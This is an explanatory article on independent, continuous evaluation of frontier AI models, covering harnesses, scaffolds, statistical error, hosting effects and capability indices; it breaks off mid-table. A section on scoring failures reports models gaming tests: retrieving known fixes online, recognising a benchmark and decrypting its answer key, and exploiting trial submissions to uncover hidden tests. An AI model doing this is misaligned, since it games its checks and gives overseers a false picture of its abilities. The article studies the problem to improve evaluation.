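# Continuous Independent Evaluation of Frontier AI Models: Many Benchmarks, Public Results and Ties to Developers

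## What makes an evaluation independent, continuous and public

Companies that build large AI models publish test results for them at launch. Outside organisations also run each new model through a set of tests and post the scores online, usually next to those of models they tested earlier. Researchers, officials and businesses choosing a product can then compare systems that few of them could test for themselves. People call this work benchmarking, third-party evaluation or running a leaderboard. Its present form dates from about 2022.

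When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, both the company and outside groups published scores, as is usual. OpenAI's launch page listed results such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models on quality, speed and price, had scored Astra at 53 on an index that combines several tests, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The research group Epoch AI uses a different scale, on which Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by three points on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, whose test consists of small, unfamiliar puzzle games, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

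### The basic terms

Each of those tests is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is a proxy for some larger ability, and it can be a rough one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index at the time, met the standard for an employee.

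OpenAI's 72.6% is a *self-reported score*, a result that a developer publishes about its own model.

The *harness* is the software that sends the tasks to the model and scores the answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores under two harnesses. Under the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The second harness, fitted to the developer's own interface, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the second harness. On the low reasoning setting, where the model does less computation before acting, its score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the second shows how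 well each model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

A *scaffold* is software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, such as running code, reading the output and trying again. On a benchmark of 82 drug-discovery tasks, Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, lists Astra at 68.7 with a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and at 65.4 with OpenAI's own Codex. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but separate entries make sense because Scale tested the model and scaffold together. Terminology varies in the field, and OpenAI calls Codex a harness.

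*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or their answers, which inflates its score. Epoch AI warns about contamination on MATH Level 5, a set of hard problems from school mathematics competitions, because developers have tuned many models on mathematical material that may overlap with the benchmark.

### Independence

At a minimum, an *independent evaluator* did not build the model it tests and is not owned or governed by the model's developer. The developer can still help choose, run or pay for the tests, or influence what the public sees and when.

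Artificial Analysis independently runs tests on every company's models, but some of those tests, and their idea of what a good answer looks like, came from one of the companies, OpenAI. The catalogue in *AI Model Evaluations* includes HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and a test adapted from an OpenAI dataset of professional tasks.

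Evaluators do not always run the benchmarks themselves, either. On its site, Epoch AI combines results from its own runs with results from other organisations' leaderboards, labels which are which, and relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify the outside results.

Evaluators also need money to test each new model. One run of Astra on ARC Prize's test, using the standard harness and the highest reasoning setting, cost $26,098. Epoch AI gets most of its benchmarking budget from philanthropic grants and donations, with dedicated grants and commissioned work for certain projects. Meta, which builds its own models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI in 2025.

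Developers can also influence evaluators by choosing who gets *pre-release access* to a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed in June that Anthropic had let it test Claude Fable 5 before the public release. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on the model's results, so ARC Prize had evidently tested it before general release as well. Early access is a favour because it lets an evaluator publish on launch day, when most people are looking.

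### Continuity

A one-off study can be independent but out of date within three months. An evaluation is continuous if the evaluator adds new models as they appear, keeps the test settings the same, and leaves old models in the record. Evaluators can add new models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, and by 23 October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had reported its place on Epoch AI's index.

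The benefit of keeping old models in the evaluation takes longer to appear. In Epoch AI's data, the line of record-setting models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored about 137 points in September 2024. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Nobody could work out this trend from launch announcements, because each developer chooses which tests to report and which rivals to include.

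Keeping settings stable is the hard part, because benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On one of Scale's software-engineering tests, the top three entries all score above 99%, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Evaluators therefore replace tests, which changes the scores of models that have not themselves changed. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with two new benchmarks, three upgraded ones and three removed. Astra's score rose from 53 in September to 57. The gap between the best model overall and the best "open weights" model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download it, grew from 3 points to 12. (Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weights model in this comparison, had not yet had its weights released.) Anyone who compared the two versions without noticing the change would have concluded that open models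 had suddenly fallen much further behind. R&D World, a trade publication, reported a score of 61 for Astra on the same firm's ranking, which matches neither version. An index score is therefore hard to interpret without its date and version number.

Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by keeping retired tests on its site. In November 2026, 15 of the 38 individual benchmarks in its catalogue were labelled "Legacy".

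### Publicity and the ladder of auditability

Almost every evaluator would describe its results as public, but public results vary widely in *auditability*, the degree to which someone other than the evaluator can trace, check and repeat them. Auditability rises in steps, each of which adds to the one before.

| What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| 1. The score alone | Whether other people quote it correctly, and where it stands among other published scores |
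| 2. The settings: prompt, number of runs, reasoning level, harness | Whether two scores are comparable, and why they might differ |
| 3. The code | How the harness puts the questions and awards the points |
| 4. Item-level records: the saved prompt, answer and score for each task | Whether each mark was fair, and whether the marks add up to the average |
| 5. The full set of questions and answers | Whether the questions are sound and the answer key is right; anyone can repeat the test on any model |

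An old discrepancy shows why the second step matters. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It guessed, plausibly, that different settings caused the gap, but it could not identify which ones because those who report benchmark results often leave out the prompt and the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are).

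Evaluation code can also explain other odd scores. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, although random guessing would score about 25%. Epoch AI's harness gives credit only if the reply contains the word "Answer" followed by a letter in a set form, so a model that picks the right option but words it differently gets no credit. A reader who knows this rule can see that the 15% partly measures formatting. Epoch AI publishes its task code for five benchmarks and describes it as the same as, or extremely close to, the code it ran. It has said that it plans to link every result to the exact version of the code.

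Item-level records matter most when an average combines different kinds of results. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked some requests, and an evaluator could then either count the task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis found the older model answering roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5's score therefore includes answers from Opus 4.8, and an outsider could separate the two models' results only with item-level records. Epoch AI has published such records since early 2025 through an online log viewer.

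The fourth step usually entails the fifth, since a saved prompt normally contains the question, and evaluators start to hold back at this point. Epoch AI shows records for only ten public questions from FrontierMath, its benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics, and withholds all records for MATH Level 5 because of a copyright discussion. Artificial Analysis compromised on its test of factual knowledge by releasing a subset of the questions, chosen so that models' accuracy and error patterns on the subset match those on the private remainder. Outsiders can inspect the released questions but have to take the company's word that the match holds.

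There is a little evidence on how far up the ladder benchmarks usually get. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* the launch of Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch AI project that audits the quality of benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart reported the results for eight benchmarks. One was graded Verified, three were graded Flawed, and the reviewers lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four. Eight is a small number, and Epoch AI may not have picked typical cases, but even specialists who set out to check these benchmarks could not reach a verdict on half of them.

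### A short history

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models established much of this approach in November 2022 with HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Its researchers ran 30 models under the same conditions and published the prompts and the models' replies. Until then, developers had tested their models on such different things that any two were hard to compare.

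Two popular leaderboards followed in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, opened the Open LLM Leaderboard, where anyone could submit such a model for automatic testing. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes instead of fixed tasks. Each visitor puts their own question to two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. Companies' private testing of unreleased models there later became controversial. Artificial Analysis began publishing its comparisons around the start of 2024.

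Epoch AI (2024) launched its Benchmarking Hub on 27 November with only two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. It presented the hub as an independent view in a field that often relied on developers' claims. The following February, Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) added question-by-question records and said that some other leaderboards had fallen behind or stopped. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard a few weeks later.

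Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Scale are still adding models in late 2026. Scale's leaderboards cover more than 20 benchmarks and more than 100 models. Artificial Analysis has a larger database, with 734 models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its page for a model released in November.

### Four views and two trade-offs

Evaluators and the people who rely on their work disagree about how to evaluate models well. Much of the disagreement comes from two trade-offs.

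The more of a test an evaluator publishes, the easier it is to check, but the likelier its questions are to end up in the next model's training data. Some conclude that evaluators should publish every record, because outsiders can't correct errors they can't see. Others would keep the test questions private, because even a carefully audited score means little if the model has already studied the answers. Artificial Analysis has been moving towards privacy. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of version 5 of its index, a majority for the first time. Scale adds the rule that it lists a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts.

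The other trade-off is between access and independence. A developer can offer an evaluator early versions, internal documents and conversations with staff, but it can attach conditions to all of them. Some models cannot be tested without such help. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, for example, so outsiders could not evaluate it independently. Some people accept that loss and want evaluators to test only the products any customer can buy, so that they owe the developer nothing. Others want "embedded" evaluators who work inside the companies with access close to an employee's, because the most capable systems exist there first and customers may never see them. An evaluator's position on one trade-off does not determine its position on the other. It can guard its questions closely and still refuse all help from developers, or it can work inside a company and publish nearly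 everything it finds.

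## How a benchmark score is produced and what can distort it

GPQA Diamond is a simple benchmark, so it is a useful example of how a score is produced. It has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which its creators chose from a set of 448 because experts answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. A model needs no tools or reference material to answer them. Artificial Analysis still runs the benchmark on new models, but no longer counts it towards the index in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

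### From question to percentage

The harness first puts the question and its four options into a *prompt template*, the standard wording that surrounds them. It may add a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator sets the temperature, which affects how the software chooses among these tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. At 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer on each try.

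Researchers at Epoch AI compared four public harnesses and found that each handles these choices differently. The table adds the settings that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis use for their own leaderboards.

| Setup | Instruction on how to answer | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | 0 for models that it reaches over the internet |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then finish with a line such as "Answer: B" | 0.5 |
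| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Give the final answer as a letter | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | Finish with a line such as "Answer: B" | 0.5 |
| Artificial Analysis | Finish with a line such as "Answer: B" | 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another |
| Epoch AI | Think step by step, then finish with a line such as "Answer: B" | Each model's default |

The harness then sends the prompt to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The request includes a limit on the length of the reply. Artificial Analysis allows 16,384 tokens for ordinary models and as many as the developer permits for reasoning models. A limit that is too low cuts a model off before it reaches an answer. OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss 120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly.

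The model's reply is text, often several paragraphs long, and the harness has to find the answer letter in it. Epoch AI accepts only one form of answer, the rule that caused problems for Yi-34B-Chat. Artificial Analysis looks for the same form first, then tries eight looser patterns, such as "answer is B" or a single letter at the end. It takes the last match in case the model corrected an earlier answer. A correct answer in one of these looser forms can therefore receive credit from Artificial Analysis but not from Epoch AI.

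The harness then compares the letter with the answer key, scores it 1 or 0, and averages the scores. Epoch AI runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times, so its published percentage for a model usually averages 3,168 answers to only 198 questions.

### How much of a gap is chance

The variety in the table matters less than it appears to, at least for this benchmark. Epoch AI researchers ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when the researchers didn't change the setup.

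The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the score and its true value due to chance alone. For questions with only right and wrong answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 77%, the middle of the range, on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 71% to 83%, so 74% and 80% are both well inside it.

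A comparison of two scores is even less certain, because each has its own error. For single runs at 74% and 80%, the errors are 3.1 and 2.8 points, which combine to √(3.1² + 2.8²) = 4.2 points. The gap on this test would have to exceed about 8 points to rule out luck at the usual standard.

More runs help, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two kinds of luck: which questions happened to make it into the test, and how the model happened to answer them on the day. He treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool that the evaluator never sees. The variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is then

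(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variation in the model's chance of success from question to question, W is the average randomness in its answer to any one question, K is the number of runs and n is the number of questions. Extra runs shrink W/K and leave V untouched.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. Two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. On a test of 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points after one run, 2.5 after four and 2.2 after 16, and more runs can't bring it below 2.1. Epoch AI's 16 runs therefore achieve nearly all the reduction that repetition can provide. To bring the error down to 1 point in this example, an evaluator would need more than 800 questions, however often the model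 answered them.

The floor matters when readers treat the score as a measure of general scientific ability, but they can ignore it if they only want to know how a model does on these particular 198 questions.

When two models take the same test, the choice of questions affects both scores, and part of that effect cancels out when the scores are compared. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a gap between 74% and 80% falls from 4.2 points to about 3.0, which puts the gap at the very edge of statistical significance. This method requires no extra test runs, but it does require both models' results on every question, or at least the correlation between them, and a table of average scores doesn't include either.

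The simple formula can also make a score look too precise. It assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage or the same question translated into many languages. When Miller accounted for this in DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

Miller advises evaluators against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness. At that setting, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. In his example this triples V, the part that repetition can't reduce. It can also shift the average, so the evaluator measures a slightly different model.

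### Getting access to the model

The evaluator makes all the choices described so far, but someone else usually owns the computers that run the model. An open-weights model may be available from a dozen hosting companies. Epoch AI's researchers tested five open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. The choice of host affected every model's score.

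Some of the causes were mundane. Hosts refused requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty replies, or cut replies off early because their real length limit was lower than the advertised one. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, so gpt-oss performed the same on low, medium and high. (OpenRouter paid for the credits that the researchers used on its platform. They kept editorial control, and published this fault along with the rest.)

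The researchers made the test deliberately strict. They retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, whereas Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before posting a score on its own leaderboard. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, manually reviews any remaining failures, and withholds results compromised by persistent failures. The published differences between hosts are therefore larger than those that would remain in a careful evaluator's results.

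Retries only catch faults that produce an error, though. A model on the wrong reasoning setting still returns a complete, fluent answer, but a somewhat worse one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found two more such problems while testing nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Some providers replaced a model without notice and kept its name. Services like OpenRouter could also, by default, serve the same model at different levels of numerical precision, which companies reduce to save money.

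These problems are worst when a model has just been released. The hosts in Epoch AI's test served GLM-4.6, then a recent model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New models tend to arrive with bugs that engineers fix over the following weeks, but evaluators want to publish on the first day. A disappointing early score for an open model may therefore be due more to its host than to the model itself. The developer's own service is the natural reference point, but it often has weaker data security guarantees, so evaluators may not want to send it private questions.

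The type of interface can matter even more than the host. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, found that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau², a test of simulated customer service, when the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and 64 when it didn't. (Epoch AI's researchers cite this 23-point gap under the name of the original test, tau-bench.) The reasoning was lost because OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which many developers copy, had no way to return it. Passing the reasoning back added 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but only 2.2 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

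MiniMax sells access to M2 and recommends its own interface, so it had an incentive to publicise the gap. But ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by even more, partly from the same cause. GPQA Diamond isn't affected by this problem because each question is a single request, with no earlier reasoning to lose.

### Agents and their scaffolds

Most of the benchmarks that now separate the best models test them as *agents*, which work through a task over many steps with tools. The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to change the code. The harness then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

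The scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified far more than the prompt affects scores on GPQA Diamond. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, and its researchers call the choice of scaffold the biggest single influence on performance. One reason is that developers train their models to work with particular tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that when models ran the benchmark with a standard set of tools, some often could not call them, and each such failure counted as an unsolved task.

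In a larger experiment, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weights models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running every combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Under a scaffold called R2E-Gym, at the temperatures their developers suggest, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. Under the researchers' own minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. DeepSWE-preview had been trained with R2E-Gym, and Devstral-2 evidently worked poorly with it.

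The repeated runs also show how noisy agent tests are. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One different step early on can lead an agent to a completely different solution. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with R2E-Gym, but it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five tries and only 15.5% in all five. Runs still varied at temperature 0, because the software that runs large models introduces small variations of its own. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score under the minimal scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's warning.

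If the scaffold matters this much, a leaderboard may not reliably rank the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem on the nine benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues' collection. It defines a ranking's reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, so 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of a model and a scaffold, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for models themselves.

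Their formula for ranking models on one benchmark has the same shape as Miller's:

M / (M + A/t + B/s + C/(t × s))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. A is the variation from models that happen to suit particular tasks, B is the variation from models that happen to suit particular scaffolds, and C is the remaining variation. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. Adding tasks shrinks A/t and C/(t × s) but not B/s. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

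Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.15, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.58. The highest was 0.85, for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers. These estimates are rough because no benchmark in the collection had more than three scaffolds.

### One standard scaffold or each model's best

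An evaluator can run every model with the same scaffold or give each model the one that suits it best. The argument for a standard scaffold is that the comparison is fair because no model gets special treatment. If evaluators adjust the scaffold for each model, they may keep adjusting until the score goes up, and the result then partly reflects their effort. Artificial Analysis takes the standard approach, using a small set of common scaffolds for all models.

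However, customers use models through Claude Code or Codex, and a standard scaffold can understate what a model can do. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. With a plain scaffold that only offers a command line, the largest scored 50.5% and the smallest 37.4%. With OpenAI's Codex, the same two models scored 54.7% and 52.1%. A buyer who saw only the plain-scaffold scores would think the smallest model much weaker than it is in Codex.

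The choice of scaffold can also change a model's ranking. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* test of understanding large codebases, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 33.3 and ties for second place when run with Claude Code, but scores 30 and ranks seventh with mini-SWE-agent. A model does not always score higher with its developer's scaffold, as Astra's two results on drug discovery showed.

A standard scaffold is not neutral either, because somebody has to choose its tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a compromise in which the model works in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a tool for applying changes in OpenAI's style. Standard scaffolds also go out of date. When Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly and it had to test the key models again. The following day it added Claude Code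 and Codex as alternative scaffolds.

Publishing both kinds of result, as ARC Prize does, seems best when an evaluator has the resources. A company choosing a coding tool needs the score of the whole product, while someone worried about what skilled users could do with a model needs the highest score anyone can get from it. Neither score supports a claim about the model alone. To support such a claim, Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models with several scaffolds and reporting how much their ranking changes.

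### The machine underneath

Agents install software, run programs and wait for results, so the computer they work on can affect their scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

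Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes, and the score hardly moved because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than crashes fell. The added resources made the test easier by letting the model use heavier methods, such as installing a whole suite of data-analysis software where a leaner agent would write the mathematics itself.

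Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers, though they did not measure this. A developer can set machines aside for its tests, which an outside evaluator can't easily do. The engineers advise being sceptical of any lead under 3 points on such a leaderboard unless the two setups are known to match.

### When the scoring goes wrong

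On GPQA Diamond, marking an answer means comparing the model's letter with the correct one. For an agent, someone has to define success in a way that a program can check. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer it has booked a flight, and the program should check whether the reservation is in the database.

Even sensible automatic tests can miss a lot. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR showed solutions that had passed the tests in Epoch AI's published runs to people who maintain such software, and they would have rejected many of them. The tests themselves can also be faulty. Brand and Denain estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bad, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

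When a program can't grade the work, evaluators use another language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the score. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies for its office-work test, to limit any bias towards a judge's own family of models.

The newest problem is that capable agents can score without doing the task. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so the fixes are often online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its maximum setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor blocked most internet access and removed the project's history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop was smaller than 63% would suggest, so the model could evidently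 solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, and this uneven effect is what most distorts comparisons. On a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the open environment and by 6 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress came from the open environment. Cursor competes with the companies it audited and promotes its own private benchmark, but its model, Composer 2.5, lost more than any other, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain also notes that the prompt affects how often models do this, and that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history. Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified already blocks both routes.

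Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model noticed a question's suspicious structure while working on BrowseComp, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. After a better detector flagged three more such cases, Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a separate multi-agent setup, the detector flagged 11 problems, and the model still got eight of them right after Anthropic blocked the leaks.

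On other tests, the result depends on how such cases are scored. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes the model using trial submissions to uncover hidden tests. METR's standard rule counts such exploits as failures and gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives about 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR does not consider its test reliable in that range, since only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

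## How scores from many benchmarks are combined and kept current

METR's test had too few tasks long enough to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, and most benchmarks eventually become too easy for the best models. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks saturate within years, and some within months. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath.

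*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in test design. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but not to differences elsewhere. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has only a few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. Tracking progress over several years therefore takes many tests, and no model has taken all of them. Ho and colleagues' data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks and included 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about one in five.

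Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is and adjusts for it, because a plain average of the available scores would favor models that were given easier tests. Artificial Analysis runs the same nine tests on each model and takes a weighted average.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI borrowed its method from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a single capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses the same formula as Ho and colleagues' paper:

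expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, more on an easier test and less on a harder one.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2. One model takes only the easier test and scores 88%. Since 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88, its capability is about 2. Another model takes only the harder test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 2. The two models get the same capability estimate even though they took different tests.

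This only works if we already know that the tests are 2 units apart. We can't work that out from those two models' scores, but we can from models that took both tests. If a third model scored 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one, its capability is 1 unit above the easier test's difficulty and 1 unit below the harder test's, so the gap is 2. A fourth model with 50% and 12% would imply the same gap. If no model had taken both tests, and no chain of other tests connected them, any gap would fit the data equally well. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative.

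The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Under the same formula, gains in capability become harder to detect as a benchmark saturates. One more point of capability raises the expected ARC-AGI score by about 5 percentage points for a model at 50%, but by only about 0.2 for a model at 99%, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

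Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, choosing the values that minimized the total squared gap between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. It publishes the average as the model's score, with a 90% interval. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval shows how uncertain its position is relative to them.

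Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU, it relies on developers' own reports. It first adjusts the scores for guessing. On a test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 55% becomes (55 − 25) / 75 = 40%. It also corrects for known errors in a test, and uses only the corrected version of FrontierMath for models tested on both.

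The formula converts a model's overall score into an expected score on a given test. GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 166, and Lee reported 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken both. On a test of difficulty 166 with ARC-AGI's slope, GPT-6 Astra should score 50% and Sol 30%. With WeirdML's slope, Sol should score 42%.

Google DeepMind paid for the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses the funding and says Epoch AI holds full rights to the index. It also links to the code, so anyone can check whether the calculation favours Google's models.

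### Order and distance

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* argues, however, that these distances come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do with IQ, where nobody can show that a rise from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130.

Some evidence suggests that the order of models is more trustworthy than the distances between them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI of a given quality gets cheaper. In his main estimate, the price falls by 0.73 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 52%. When he removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 is perfect, but the gaps between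 models did change, and the estimated price trend moved by 0.49.

Epoch AI's index could have the same weakness, which matters for claims such as the rise of 14 points a year in the best score. Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons, which come from a different method. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so equal steps on their scale corresponded fairly well to equal multiples of task length. This was good support for the scale's spacing, but METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so agreement between the two is no longer an independent check.

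### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The other index needs no statistical fitting. Artificial Analysis groups nine tests into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. These are the tests in version 5.0.1, the current one:

| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: office projects that span several weeks | 91 | 15% | Yes |
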